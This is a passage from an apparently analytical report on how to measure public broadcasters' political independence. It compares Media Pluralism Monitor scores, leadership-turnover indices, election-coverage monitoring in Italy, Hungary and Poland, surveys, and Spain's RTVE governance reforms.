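The three groups average 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives 83 per cent, at the top of the high band. The funding answers are the least certain. If both were medium, the result would be 67 per cent, at the bottom of the same band.

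The Centre also weights questions by type. On the simplest reading of the rule it adopted in 2025, the average of the two legal questions on coverage would have a weight of √2 and the single question on practice a weight of 1. The coverage score would then be 0.56 and the total 85 per cent, which is very high risk.

Hungary's public service code, covered by question 144, lowers the country's risk score from 94 to 83 per cent under simple averaging, although the code did not prevent biased news.

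In 2015 the Monitor's legal questions had yes-or-no answers, and separate questions covered practice. In 2026, only question 144 asks simply whether a rule exists. Questions 143, 146 and 149 have three possible answers, and a country with a well-written law can miss the best grade if it implements that law poorly. This makes the scores more realistic, but it also makes the answers unsuitable for testing whether legal protection leads to independence, because poor compliance worsens the legal answers as well as the practical ones.

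Question 147, like the turnover measures, can make an obedient broadcaster look independent. Under its instructions, teams look for evidence of systematic conflicts over appointments and dismissals. They rate the risk as medium if there are occasional attempts at interference and low if there are none. A board that resists a minister's two attempts to interfere may therefore get a worse rating than one that always chooses somebody the minister likes.

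### Scores for 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 edition of the Media Pluralism Monitor, the indicator for public service media averaged 41 per cent across the EU. That is medium-low risk, but almost half of the countries were in higher risk bands. Blagojev and colleagues found particularly severe risks in Malta, Hungary, Slovakia, Romania, Poland, Italy, Greece and Croatia.

The Centre's country summaries for 2026 give scores for whole areas. The table combines the figures for Hungary with those in *Bulgaria 2026*, *Italy 2026*, *France 2026*, *The Czech Republic 2026*, *Latvia 2026* and *Denmark 2026*. The figures for Serbia, an EU candidate, come from *Serbia in "high-risk" zone for media pluralism* (2026), published by NUNS, an association of Serbian journalists.

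| Country | Political Independence | Risk level for this area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 81% | High | 74% |
| Hungary | 80% | High | 75% |
| Bulgaria | 54% | Medium-high | 64% |
| Italy | 48% | Medium-low | 51% |
| France | 39% | Medium-low | 46% |
| Czechia | 35% | Medium-low | 51% |
| Latvia | 34% | Medium-low | 49% |
| Denmark | 24% | Low | 34% |

The EU's overall average was 49 per cent, and Sweden scored best at 26 per cent, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). Overall scores depend heavily on matters unrelated to public broadcasting, such as the concentration of media ownership. Even the area score is a poor guide to a single broadcaster. Italy's was medium-low in 2026, although its public broadcaster had been among the most exposed in the EU a year earlier.

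Every EU country has a law on how its public broadcaster is governed, but Blagojev and colleagues found very high risks in the procedures of ten: Spain, Slovakia, Poland, Malta, Italy, Hungary, Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria and Cyprus. In Italy, Rai's president needs the support of two thirds of a parliamentary committee, which should force the parties to compromise. But the economy minister proposes the chief executive, and the board, where the governing coalition has a majority, makes the appointment. In 2024 the board appointed a chief executive backed by the government, while the parties failed to agree on a president.

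Similar rules can also carry different risks in different countries. Ministers have a direct role in top appointments in both Malta and Ireland, but the Monitor expresses much less concern about Ireland because other parts of the Irish system work.

Funding is a widespread weakness, with an average risk in the medium-high band. Bulgaria's government pays its public broadcasters for each hour of programming, at a rate based on a standard that ministers endorse. Romania's parliament can approve or reject its broadcasters' funds without using any performance criteria, so their managers cannot plan several years ahead.

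### Nineteen countries in 2015

The older questionnaire allows a clearer comparison because it kept law and practice apart. In *Monitoring Political Independence of Public Service Media* (2016), Šimunjak analysed the answers that teams in nineteen EU countries gave in June 2015. Each broadcaster's score was the average of its scores for the appointment of managers and for funding. Each of those was the average of a legal score and a practical score.

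Fourteen of the nineteen countries had laws that provided for fair and transparent appointments. Six of those fourteen had no body to monitor whether politicians obeyed the law, and a seventh, Poland, had a body without effective powers. That left seven with adequate safeguards: Finland, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden. In Finland, Latvia and Sweden the teams found evidence that politicians had tried to influence the boards. Only Germany, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal had adequate safeguards and applied them well.

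These counts depend partly on what the Monitor considers adequate. The Netherlands failed the legal test because it had no monitoring body, yet its appointments were rated low risk overall. The practical test is also imperfect, since an attempt to influence a Swedish board does not show that the board gave way.

On appointments and funding combined, five broadcasters were rated at high risk, six at medium and eight at low. Hanretty's turnover scores do not depend on expert opinion, so they provide a rough check on these ratings.

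| Risk in 2015 | Countries | Average of Hanretty's turnover scores |
|---|---|---|
| High | Cyprus, Malta, Romania, Slovenia, Spain | 0.63 (three countries) |
| Medium | Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia | 0.69 (six countries) |
| Low | Croatia, Czechia, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden | 0.78 (five countries) |

The averages are in the expected order, but the groups are small and overlap considerably. Ireland, at medium risk, had a turnover score of 0.88, while Portugal, at low risk, had only 0.57. The two measures also cover different periods. Portugal stopped direct state grants to its broadcaster in 2013 and in 2014 gave an independent council the task of choosing the board. Turnover in earlier decades could not reflect either change, and Šimunjak warned that it was too early to know how well the new law would work.

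### Croatia as a test of the forecast

Croatia's public broadcaster, HRT, was at low risk in 2015 for both appointments and funding. A right-wing coalition came to power at the end of that year, and HRT's director general was dismissed early in 2016. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, urged the Croatian government to protect HRT's independence. Hanretty's measure of political vulnerability counts cases like this, in which a broadcaster's chief leaves soon after a change of government.

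Šimunjak points out that a risk score measures how exposed a broadcaster is to interference, not whether anyone has interfered with it. A broadcaster at high risk may be independent, and one at low risk may still come under political influence. On this view, a single dismissal does not refute the Croatian score.

This defence is sound in general but weak for Croatia, where the exposure already existed. In 2012 the country began letting a simple majority in parliament appoint HRT's director general, so a new coalition could install its own choice without opposition votes. The Croatian team for the 2025 edition described the change as a significant deterioration, but the 2015 team had recorded a low risk when the rule had been in force for about three years. For the questionnaire, the 2015 team had to judge whether the appointment procedure was fair and transparent, and a procedure can be both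 even if the government controls it.

Poland's public broadcaster was rated at medium risk in 2015, and early in 2016 the president signed a law that let the government appoint and dismiss its managers. The old law could be reasonably safe even while a new majority was preparing to replace it. A score based on existing rules will miss this danger unless the researchers also ask how easily a government can change those rules.

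The Monitor also rated Lithuania low risk for appointments in 2015, years before the dispute over whether LRT's council had tried to dismiss its director general. But a few cases cannot show whether the scores are useful forecasts. Researchers could test this by grouping broadcasters by risk level across all the Monitor's editions and counting how many lost their chief within six months of each later change of government. If the scores measure exposure to interference well, losses should be more common in the high-risk group. The test would need many changes of government and would have to separate the answers about law from those about practice. The answers about practice already record past interference, and a country where governments have replaced the chief before may well see it happen again.

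Czechia's Political Independence score for 2026 is 35 per cent, near the bottom of the medium-low risk band. A new government led by Andrej Babiš took office after the October 2025 election and announced that it would abolish the licence fee, possibly from 2027, and fund public media from the state budget. The Centre warns in its summary of increasing risk to public media, but the low area score gives little sign of it.

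### Classifying outlets around the world

The State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), tries to describe the present condition of public and state-run media. It classifies them by who funds them, who controls their governing bodies and whether the government controls their editorial decisions. The classes range from state-controlled media to independent public media, with several kinds of partial control between them.

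State Media Monitor (2025) classed 512 of 606 outlets, about 85 per cent, as captured or controlled. State-controlled media were the largest class, with 392 outlets, including 116 in sub-Saharan Africa and 86 in Asia. The project's founder, Marius Dragomir, called the downward trend over five years "a serious warning" in MJRC's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025).

In the last of those years, the share rose by only about half a percentage point. The project had classed 505 of 601 outlets as captured or controlled in 2024, and the number of other outlets then fell from 96 to 94. Such totals can also change when an outlet closes, without any government capture. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Europe in 2025* (2025) reports that Liechtenstein's public broadcaster shut down, leaving the country with no public service broadcasting. The percentage also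 gives each outlet the same weight, regardless of audience size.

A classification of this kind can change soon after an election, even if the law stays the same. *When the Ballot Box Becomes a Broadcast Booth* (Jasin, 2025) discusses five European countries whose public media recently changed class: Spain, Greece, Slovenia, Slovakia and Poland. New governments often begin by filling the broadcaster's governing bodies with loyalists, although a few have tried to undo their predecessors' control. The classes therefore follow events more closely than an exposure score does. But they depend on a judgment about editorial control, and they do not show how close an outlet is to changing class.

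### Experts who rely on the same reports

Some surveys skip the detailed questions and ask experts how independent they think a broadcaster is. Šimunjak cites the European Media Systems Survey of 2010, in which experts rated public media in the Nordic countries as the most independent. They gave the lowest ratings in the EU to Italy, Malta, Romania and Slovakia. Šimunjak points out that such answers reflect experts' perceptions, which may differ from reality.

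The Monitor gave similar results. Its 2014 edition put Italy at high risk for appointments, and in 2015 Malta and Romania were at high risk overall. This agreement is limited evidence that the results are accurate, because specialists in a small country read the same newspapers and know one another's opinions. A broadcaster's reputation can influence every answer and may last for years after the facts have changed.

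The organisations that publish these assessments also use some of the same sources. The Monitor's teams are told to consult press, academic and campaign-group reports when they judge appointments. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2025) put 35 questions about public media to 29 respondents, some from its own network, and also used earlier reports. MJRC's *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, which covers eight EU countries, found public media vulnerable despite formal safeguards. It also uses a questionnaire, described in IPI's *Media Capture Monitoring Report Methodology*. If all of these assessments agree about a broadcaster, they may be repeating the same few observations.

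The Monitor's procedures partly address this criticism. Local researchers can read sources in the national language and judge which are reliable, and the Centre requires evidence for their answers. In 2015, any team that rejected an outside expert's criticism had to explain why. These checks should catch carelessness and individual bias, but they are less likely to catch an opinion that the team and its reviewers share, as the low rating for Croatia suggests.

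### Averages and changing questions

The Monitor's averages can hide a serious failure in one area, just as Hanretty's legal index can. Suppose a broadcaster gets the worst answer to all three governance questions because the law fails to protect appointments and politicians systematically interfere in the choice of both managers and editors. If its coverage and funding are faultless, its score is 33 per cent, which the Monitor calls low risk. That combination is unlikely to last, since loyal editors would probably affect the coverage, but it could easily exist in the first months after a government takes control.

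Šimunjak's study rated Latvia and Lithuania as medium risk overall because it averaged their low risk for appointments with their high risk for funding. The state provided more than 70 per cent of the Latvian broadcaster's money, and Lithuania's came to depend entirely on state funding when an advertising ban took effect in 2015. If each broadcaster's worse result had determined its rating, as Gran and Patterson's reasoning about the weakest guarantee implies it should, nine would have been at high risk instead of five, with Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland added.

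Šimunjak acknowledges that including other mechanisms, such as board members' terms of office, might have changed the results, and says that time and resources limited the number of questions. In 2025, Blagojev and colleagues gave more space to describing each problem and less to comparing scores. This helps anyone who reads the country reports, but a journalist or official who uses only the percentages will still miss an individual failure.

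Changes in the questions make it hard to compare a country's scores over time. The Centre added or altered 40 of its 200 questions for the 2025 edition, and warns in *MPM 2025 results* (2025) that the scores are "not strictly comparable" with earlier ones. In the indicator for public service media, it removed two questions on funding, extended the question about the editorial line to cover the choice of editors-in-chief, and moved in three questions on coverage outside election periods from another indicator.

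Those three questions now make up a third of the score. Suppose a broadcaster scores 1 on governance, 0.5 on funding and 0 on coverage. The average of governance and funding is 75 per cent, a high risk. Adding coverage lowers it to 50 per cent, a medium-low risk, although nothing has changed at the broadcaster. This may happen often, because Šimunjak found that many exposed broadcasters still covered elections fairly.

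The Centre defends the revisions in a 2025 article on its method, *Politics vs. press*. New technologies and laws, including the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law with rules on public media, required new questions. The Centre says its changes kept the results consistent and, as far as possible, comparable. It also cites a study of 2017 to 2023 that found rising risks from political ownership of media and biased state advertising. Blagojev and colleagues add that risk levels allow better comparison than exact percentages when the questions keep changing.

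The levels help with small movements. *MPM2023* (Nenadić, Trevisan and Bleyer-Simon, 2023) attributed slight shifts in the average score for Political Independence partly to changes in method and partly to changes in particular countries. But levels cannot correct for a large change in the questions, as the fall from 75 to 50 per cent illustrates. It would be better to publish a second score each year that used only the questions common to all recent editions. For public broadcasters, that series could separate governance and funding from coverage, so that fair programmes would not hide a government's growing power over the people who make them.

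## Evidence from programmes, journalists and audiences

Politicians who take over a public broadcaster usually want different programmes, so the most direct test of interference is to see whether the programmes change. This can expose cases that other measures miss, such as a chief executive who stays for years by pleasing ministers. But programmes also change for other reasons. A new government announces policies, and any newsroom will report them. If the government then handles a flood badly, coverage will become more hostile even though the broadcaster is as independent as before. Journalists' own opinions can also change programmes, as they did in Swedish broadcasting after 1968.

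To separate these causes, researchers need a comparison. They can compare one broadcaster's news before and after a change of government, or compare it with other channels' reports of the same events.

### Rai's news after the 2001 election

In 2001 Italy's centre-left government lost power to a centre-right coalition led by Silvio Berlusconi, who also owned the country's main private television network. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that news on Rai, the public broadcaster, moved to the right after the election. This fits their description of Rai as largely controlled by whichever coalition governs.

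A common measure of slant is the share of politicians' speaking time that each side gets. Suppose the right wins an election and its share on a public channel then rises from 40 to 56 per cent. Part of the rise would happen without any pressure, because ministers make news and now come from the right. If the right's share on an independent private channel rises from 50 to 58 per cent in the same months, events probably explain about 8 of the public channel's 16 points, and the other 8 need a different explanation.

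Italy's main private network was a poor benchmark for Rai because it belonged to the new prime minister. If his channels became friendlier to him once he was in office, subtracting their shift from Rai's would understate the change at Rai.

Durante and Knight found that the public channels remained to the left of the private ones even after the change. A researcher who compared the two networks only in 2002 might have concluded that Rai was resisting a right-wing government. A shift in a broadcaster's coverage when the government changes is better evidence of dependence than its position at one moment. Rai's news may have become more balanced if it had favoured the left before, but a broadcaster is not independent if its balance depends on who won the last election.

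The same study also used survey data to examine how viewers reacted. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to choose public channels for their news. Left-wing viewers switched from the main public channel to another one, which the left had controlled both before and after the election. These choices partly offset the change in content, so the news people watched moved to the right by less than the news Rai broadcast. Measuring each channel separately is therefore useful, since an average for the whole of Rai would hide the channel the left still controlled.

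The programmes are better evidence here than the measure of political vulnerability, which missed this episode because the changes at the top of Rai came after the measure's six-month window had closed.

### Airtime and tone in Hungary

Election observers measure coverage more simply, by timing how long each party appears and judging whether the tone is positive, neutral or negative. The result for Hungary's public television in the spring 2026 campaign was unusually clear. ODIHR (2026), the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), monitored six television channels from 9 March, about five weeks before the vote. It counted coverage of the government separately from coverage of Fidesz, the main governing party. The main challenger was Péter Magyar's TISZA party.

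| Channel | Government | Fidesz | TISZA | Tone towards TISZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% | Mostly negative |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% | Overwhelmingly negative |
| Hír TV (private) | 20% | 60% | 18% | Overwhelmingly negative |

On M1 the government and its party together had 65 per cent of the airtime, more than twice TISZA's share. The government's share alone would be weak evidence of bias, since ministers keep working during a campaign. ODIHR found coverage on the private channels RTL and ATV balanced overall, and neutral to critical towards all the main contestants and the government. Both channels covered the same campaign, so events cannot explain M1's tone.

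M1's airtime was nevertheless less lopsided than that of the private channels TV2 and Hír TV. Hír TV belongs to a pro-government foundation that owns several hundred outlets. Slanted news is therefore not enough to identify the cause of the slant, because a government may get the coverage it wants through friendly owners as easily as through its powers over a public broadcaster.

Airtime counts also leave out programmes that mention no party. M1 ran a recurring programme on the war in Ukraine, *Háború borzalmai* ("The Terrors of War"), which echoed warnings by the governing party, Fidesz, about the risk of being drawn into the war. An airtime count would attribute few of its minutes to Fidesz. Counts also miss stories that an editor decided not to run, unless someone compares the bulletin with what other newsrooms reported that day.

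Software can extend this work from a few weeks to many years. Researchers label some transcripts by hand, train a program to reproduce the labels, and then apply it to every bulletin in an archive. This makes it practical to compare coverage under several governments. But transcripts omit pictures and tone of voice, and a program trained on coverage of one government may be inaccurate for the next. For example, if it has learned to treat criticism of ministers as a sign of left-wing slant, it will mislabel criticism of a left-wing government as left-wing. Researchers need to label fresh examples from each period and check the program against them.

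The day after his party won the election, Magyar said that the new government would suspend the public media's news until it could ensure unbiased coverage, according to ARY News' *Hungary's election winner Magyar says to suspend state media news broadcast*. If this worked and observers found balanced airtime at the next election, the output would have improved. But under Hanretty's definition, a broadcaster that is fair because the government instructs it to be still lacks independence.

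### Polish television under two governments

Observers have also monitored Polish public television before and after a change of government. After the presidential run-off of July 2020, when the Law and Justice party (PiS) was in power, the head of the observers, Thomas Boserup, criticised "the lack of impartiality in the public media coverage" (OSCE, *ODIHR's Special Election Assessment Mission Observation on Poland's Presidential Elections*, 2020).

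A new government took office in December 2023 and replaced the management of the public television company, TVP. About 80 journalists then left TVP for small conservative channels such as TV Republika. ODIHR reported that most of these journalists had previously been accused of systematic political bias.

During the 2025 presidential election, the broadcasting regulator monitored one daily news programme and one weekly current affairs programme on each of four channels. It found that TVP1, TVP's main channel, favoured Rafał Trzaskowski, the candidate of the main governing party, and was critical of Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported. OSCE observers reached much the same conclusion about public television. Their agreement is useful because many people the observers interviewed considered the regulator politicised. Its chair publicly criticised only the channels that were critical of Nawrocki,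 although its own monitoring also found TV Republika biased in the opposite direction.

On this evidence TVP was biased under both governments, and the change of management in December 2023 would also count against it on the turnover measure. Together, these findings do not prove that the new government controlled the news. The private channels TVN and Polsat leaned the same way as TVP1, although the government does not appoint their managers. Many journalists in all three newsrooms may have preferred Trzaskowski. If TVP's coverage swings towards PiS the next time the party governs, as Rai's swung to the right in 2001, political control is the likelier explanation.

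Nawrocki won, as Magyar did in Hungary a year later. Neither result shows that slanted coverage had no effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted with fairer news. Election results therefore cannot be used to judge whether a broadcaster is captured.

### Broadcasters at risk that still covered campaigns fairly

If political influence consistently distorted programmes, broadcasters with weak protection should have the most biased news. Šimunjak tested this by comparing the 2015 risk scores of the nineteen broadcasters with their coverage of election campaigns. The national research teams reviewed whatever evidence they had, including content analyses and reports by regulators and campaign groups. They scored the coverage 0 for no evidence of bias, 0.5 for some evidence and 1 if it clearly favoured some political actors over others.

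| Risk to independence | Some or clear bias | No evidence of bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Low | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Bias was more common among the broadcasters at medium or high risk, but Šimunjak found no significant correlation between risk and bias. Seven of these eleven broadcasters still had balanced coverage: those of Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Romania.

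The sample was too small to show whether risk and bias are related. If they were unrelated, at least four of the five biased broadcasters would fall in the larger of the table's two groups by chance about one time in four. Only a result with all five in that group would have had a probability below one in twenty. A moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

The scoring may also have hidden some bias. A team that found no evidence of bias gave the best score, so a country where nobody had monitored the news closely could score better than one with active watchdogs. The question covered only election campaigns, when parties and regulators pay most attention to fairness. A broadcaster could be careful during those weeks and favour the government for the rest of the year.

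Šimunjak attributes this to legislation that protects the programmes separately. All nineteen countries had laws requiring fair, balanced and impartial news on public channels. All except Austria and Finland also had specific legal provisions giving political actors access to airtime during campaigns, and in Finland the broadcaster's administrative council issued guidelines before each election. A government that chooses the managers might therefore still be unable to change campaign coverage without breaking the law.

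The data offer little support for this explanation, though it is plausible. A law that all nineteen countries have cannot explain why five broadcasters showed bias and fourteen did not. Austria had no airtime law, yet its coverage was balanced, while Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain had such laws and biased coverage.

Hungary in 2026 shows the limits of these rules more clearly. The law required balanced coverage and free airtime for political advertising. The public channels provided the free airtime, but their news favoured the government. ODIHR found that the media regulator and its Media Council failed to deal with concerns about campaign coverage, so most complaints went to the National Election Commission. Before election day the commission reviewed 236 complaints and appeals, many of them about matters other than broadcasting, and rejected half on formal grounds. Its seven elected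 members regularly voted as a bloc with the governing parties' delegates. Fair news coverage is harder to measure than airtime, so enforcing a law that requires it depends on an independent body to judge the coverage.

Coverage by Poland's public broadcaster counted as balanced in 2015. The government gained control over the broadcaster's managers in 2016, and by 2020 observers found the coverage biased. Poland's medium risk score was arguably a better warning than the 2015 finding on balance.

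Hanretty's turnover scores allow another comparison. Among the eleven broadcasters at risk, those with biased campaign coverage had lower turnover scores on average.

| Campaign coverage in 2015 | Turnover scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Latvia 0.75; Slovenia 0.68; Spain 0.56; Slovakia 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | Ireland 0.88; Austria 0.85; Poland 0.75; Romania 0.65; Lithuania 0.53 | 0.73 |

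Cyprus and Malta have no turnover score. The difference is in the expected direction, but Latvia and Lithuania would each fit better in the other group, and nine broadcasters are too few for a firm conclusion. Frequent past changes of leadership, measured this way, are at best a weak guide to which exposed broadcasters will produce slanted news.

### What journalists can report

Journalists know things that outsiders cannot observe, such as whether an editor dropped a story after a phone call from a ministry. Researchers can ask them in surveys how much politicians influence their work, usually on a scale, and compare the answers between countries. But journalists may have different standards. Someone used to complete freedom may report as serious pressure a single angry call that someone used to daily instructions might hardly think worth mentioning.

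A larger problem is that political control changes which journalists are there to answer a survey. In a newsroom of 100 journalists, for example, 40 might report political pressure. If new managers drove out 30 of these and hired 30 government supporters, who felt no pressure because they agreed with what they were asked to write, only 10 per cent would report pressure in the next survey, although the broadcaster would be much less independent. The departure of some 80 journalists from TVP would affect a survey there in a similar way, whichever government had chosen their replacements. To avoid this, researchers would have to question former staff too.

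Protests by journalists are another kind of evidence. In *Pressure on Public Media* (Reporters Without Borders, 2025), Chauvel describes how Mariano Rajoy's government in Spain brought in outside journalists who shared its views. In 2018 RTVE's employees responded with months of "Black Fridays", when journalists wore black to protest against political interference. People who protest publicly take a risk, so their protest is more convincing than a questionnaire answer. It also fits the other evidence about RTVE, which had a low turnover score, a high risk score in 2015 and biased campaign coverage. But the absence of protest is weak evidence of independence, because journalists on short contracts, or in a newsroom that has already lost its critics, may stay silent under far worse pressure.

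Chauvel also reports that 15 of the 29 respondents to the Reporters Without Borders questionnaire rated the editorial independence of their country's public media as strong. The 29 were not a sample of journalists. The fifteen included the respondents for Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, all of which the Monitor had placed at medium or high risk ten years earlier. Conditions may have improved in some of these countries, but the fifteen respondents each came from a different country, so each rating depends on one person's judgment.

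### Why the public's answers follow party lines

Opinion polls reach far more people, but most viewers have never been inside a newsroom and must infer independence from what they watch and hear. Their answers are still of some use. Šimunjak cites a 2007 study by Sara Connolly and Shaun Hargreaves Heap as evidence that people trust public broadcasters more where these are more independent. This could be because viewers notice interference, or because people in some countries tend to trust institutions in general. Šimunjak also mentions the argument that direct state grants can damage a broadcaster's reputation for independence even if the government never uses them to apply pressure. Its reputation would then fall while its actual independence stayed the same.

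Party loyalty distorts the answers further, because people tend to see news that favours their own side as fair. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's viewers support the left, 40 per cent support the right and 20 per cent support neither. Under a left-wing government, 60 per cent of the left's supporters and 40 per cent of the right's trust the public broadcaster. The right then wins an election and takes control of the news, and the two figures swap. Average trust across the two groups stays at 50 per cent.

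| Group | Share of viewers | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Right | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All viewers | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The national figure is 50 per cent both times, so a poll that reports only the total would not show the takeover. The older polls that Hanretty compared with the turnover scores reported only national totals.

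Changes in trust among each party's supporters are more informative. If trust shifts from one party's supporters to the other's every time the government changes, the news probably favours whoever is in government. If one side distrusts the broadcaster under every government, the cause may be a lasting slant among its journalists, or politicians who keep telling their supporters that it is biased. Supporters of the candidate backed by PiS threatened TVP and TVN at rallies in 2025. A hostile survey answer from one of them would reflect TVP's coverage, the party's campaign against it, or both.

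Viewers also change channels, as they did in Italy. When the journalists left TVP, the conservative channels they joined gained many viewers. If loyal supporters of one party stop watching, a survey of only the broadcaster's regular audience may show that trust has risen. Researchers should therefore survey the whole population, including people who have stopped watching, and publish the results by party.

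Willingness to pay is another possible, but equally ambiguous, sign of public opinion. Only 4.1 per cent of Polish households paid the licence fee in 2022. Some of the rest may have been protesting against the news, but many people will avoid any charge that the authorities hardly enforce.

### Whether independence leaves viewers better informed

Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, asked whether people who watch public television news know more about current affairs than people who watch commercial news, and whether the difference is larger where the broadcaster has more legal independence. They used 2010 online surveys from Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Respondents answered 10 to 16 questions about hard news, such as politics and foreign affairs, and soft news, such as sport and entertainment.

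A simple comparison would be misleading because well-informed people may prefer public television in the first place. To reduce this problem, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each person was to watch public news at least five days a week, given their age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio. They then matched regular viewers with people who were equally likely to be regular viewers but were not, and compared the two groups' scores. They did the same for commercial news.

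In Norway, Canada and Japan, people who watched public or commercial news tended to know more, but public news had the stronger effect. In Britain, regular viewers of the BBC's news scored higher than similar people who watched it less, while regular viewers of its commercial rival ITV scored lower. Viewers of Channel 4, which has public duties but is funded by advertising, scored in between. In South Korea, there was almost no difference between public and commercial news, and in Italy, people who regularly watched public news knew slightly less than similar people who did not.

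Some of these results suggest that the matching did not remove every difference between audiences. Watching the news can hardly make people forget what they know, so the lower scores of ITV and Rai viewers probably reflect traits that the surveys did not measure. BBC viewers also did better on soft news, which public news bulletins are not known for, so they may have been more attentive to begin with. Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that matching removes only part of the problem. They also cite a study by Jenssen that followed the same Norwegians over time and found no evidence that news from the public broadcaster, NRK, was more informative than commercial news. Following the same people is a stronger method than matching, and NRK had one of the largest advantages in the six-country comparison.

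To explain the differences between countries, the researchers plotted each broadcaster's advantage over commercial news against Hanretty's legal protection score. Italy had the weakest protection and the worst result, while Britain and Norway had the strongest protection and the largest advantages. The turnover scores, which the study did not use, show a similar pattern, with Rai far below the broadcasters of Norway, Britain, Japan and Canada. But the other four scores are too close together to mean much, so the pattern depends heavily on Italy.

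Soroka and colleagues say that they cannot confirm the trends statistically with only six countries. Legal independence also overlaps with the other explanations they considered, so the comparison cannot show whether the law, the funding or the audience made the difference. The broadcasters with the largest advantages received most of their income from public funds and had large audiences, while Rai and South Korea's public broadcaster relied more on advertising.

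Even a firm result would be indirect evidence of independence, because a broadcaster could teach its viewers a lot about foreign elections and still protect ministers at home. Asking viewers about stories that had embarrassed the government would test independence more directly. If regular viewers of public news knew less about those stories than similar people who watched commercial news, but just as much about everything else, the most likely reason would be that the public broadcaster had played those stories down.

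## What happened when the rules were changed

Reforms test the effect of legal protection better than comparisons between countries do, because the country and the broadcaster stay the same while the rules change. The effect of the rules is still hard to isolate, since a government that changes them usually has other plans for the broadcaster too. Reforms also show what politicians do when the law is in their way. A new government that wants a different head can break the law, rewrite it, or abolish the institution and set up another.

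### Spain's RTVE

Hanretty describes how little RTVE's 1980 statute restrained governments when they chose a director general. Fernando Castedo, the first director general under the statute, had apparently signed a resignation letter before the government appointed him. He lost the job in October 1981 after the prime minister asked for his removal. A later government, led by the conservative People's Party, faxed its choice to the administrative council it was supposed to consult. The new director general was one of the party's members of parliament, and the government dismissed him twenty months later while he was abroad.

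Demands for reform grew after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, when critics accused RTVE of helping the PP government to blame Basque terrorists. The Socialist government that took office that spring promised to accept the recommendations of an independent committee. The committee wanted the board to hire a director general after an open competition, but parliament decided to elect RTVE's president itself. The 2006 law created a single board of twelve members, elected by a two-thirds majority in parliament for six-year terms. Specialists worried about a clause that allowed a simple majority to elect the president if nobody won enough support within two months.

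Hanretty calculated that the new law raised RTVE's legal protection score from 0.5 to 0.8, and forecast that its independence score would rise from 0.49 to 0.78. The law accounts for less than half of that rise. At 0.411 for each full point of legal protection, the extra 0.3 would add about 0.12, taking RTVE's independence score to only 0.61.

The other 0.17 comes from Hanretty's comparison of RTVE's actual record under the old law with the regression's prediction for the new one. That record was worse than the regression predicted for a country with Spain's law and newspaper sales, so the forecast assumed that whatever had held RTVE below its predicted score would disappear with the old law. The starting point is also uncertain, because Hanretty's table of thirty-six broadcasters lists Spanish television at 0.56.

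Spanish politicians changed the rules four more times, mostly through decree-laws, which the government issues in urgent cases and Congress, the lower house, must then approve.

| Date | Who changed the rules | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Mariano Rajoy's PP government, by decree-law | An absolute majority is enough if a first vote falls short of two thirds |
| September 2017 | Parliament, by ordinary law | The two-thirds rule returns, with an open competition for posts |
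| June 2018 | Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government, by decree-law | Parliament may choose provisional leaders without two thirds |
| October 2024 | Sánchez's government, by decree-law | An absolute majority is again enough to choose the board and president |

Ten different arrangements for running RTVE have followed one another since the 2006 law took effect.

| Head of RTVE | In office | Years |
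|---|---|---|
| Luis Fernández | January 2007 – November 2009 | 2.8 |
| Alberto Oliart | November 2009 – July 2011 | 1.7 |
| Board members in monthly rotation | July 2011 – June 2012 | 0.9 |
| Leopoldo González-Echenique | June 2012 – September 2014 | 2.3 |
| José Antonio Sánchez | October 2014 – July 2018 | 3.8 |
| Rosa María Mateo (provisional) | July 2018 – March 2021 | 2.7 |
| José Manuel Pérez Tornero | March 2021 – September 2022 | 1.5 |
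| Elena Sánchez (interim) | September 2022 – March 2024 | 1.5 |
| Concepción Cascajosa (interim) | March – December 2024 | 0.7 |
| José Pablo López | since December 2024 | |

The five permanent presidents who have left stayed 2.4 years on average, so the turnover rate (TOR) is 0.42. Spain has had two new prime ministers in this period, Rajoy in December 2011 and Pedro Sánchez in June 2018. José Antonio Sánchez's term expired the month the Socialists took office, and Mateo replaced him in July, so political vulnerability (VUL) is at least one in two.

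The change of government in 2011 is harder to classify. Oliart had already gone, so strictly speaking no chief departed after it. But the PP changed the rules the following April and installed González-Echenique in late June, as the six-month window was closing.

| How to count | TOR | VUL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five permanent presidents, 2018 only | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| The same, with 2011–12 counted as a replacement | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
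| Permanent, provisional and interim heads, 2018 only | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

On the most generous count, RTVE's score is roughly the same as it was under the old law and 0.24 below the forecast. That gap is about twice the usual error of Hanretty's regression, which typically misses a single broadcaster's score by about 0.12. The score is also below the 0.61 that the legal change alone would have produced. Two changes of government are a very small sample, but the high turnover rate does not depend on them.

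The PP won 186 of the 350 seats in Congress in 2011, well short of the 234 needed for the two-thirds majority that the 2006 rules required for appointments. It lowered the requirement within four months of taking office, so the original rules were never tested under a hostile government. This change would not have affected the score on Hanretty's legal index, which grades appointment by the legislature the same whatever majority the law requires.

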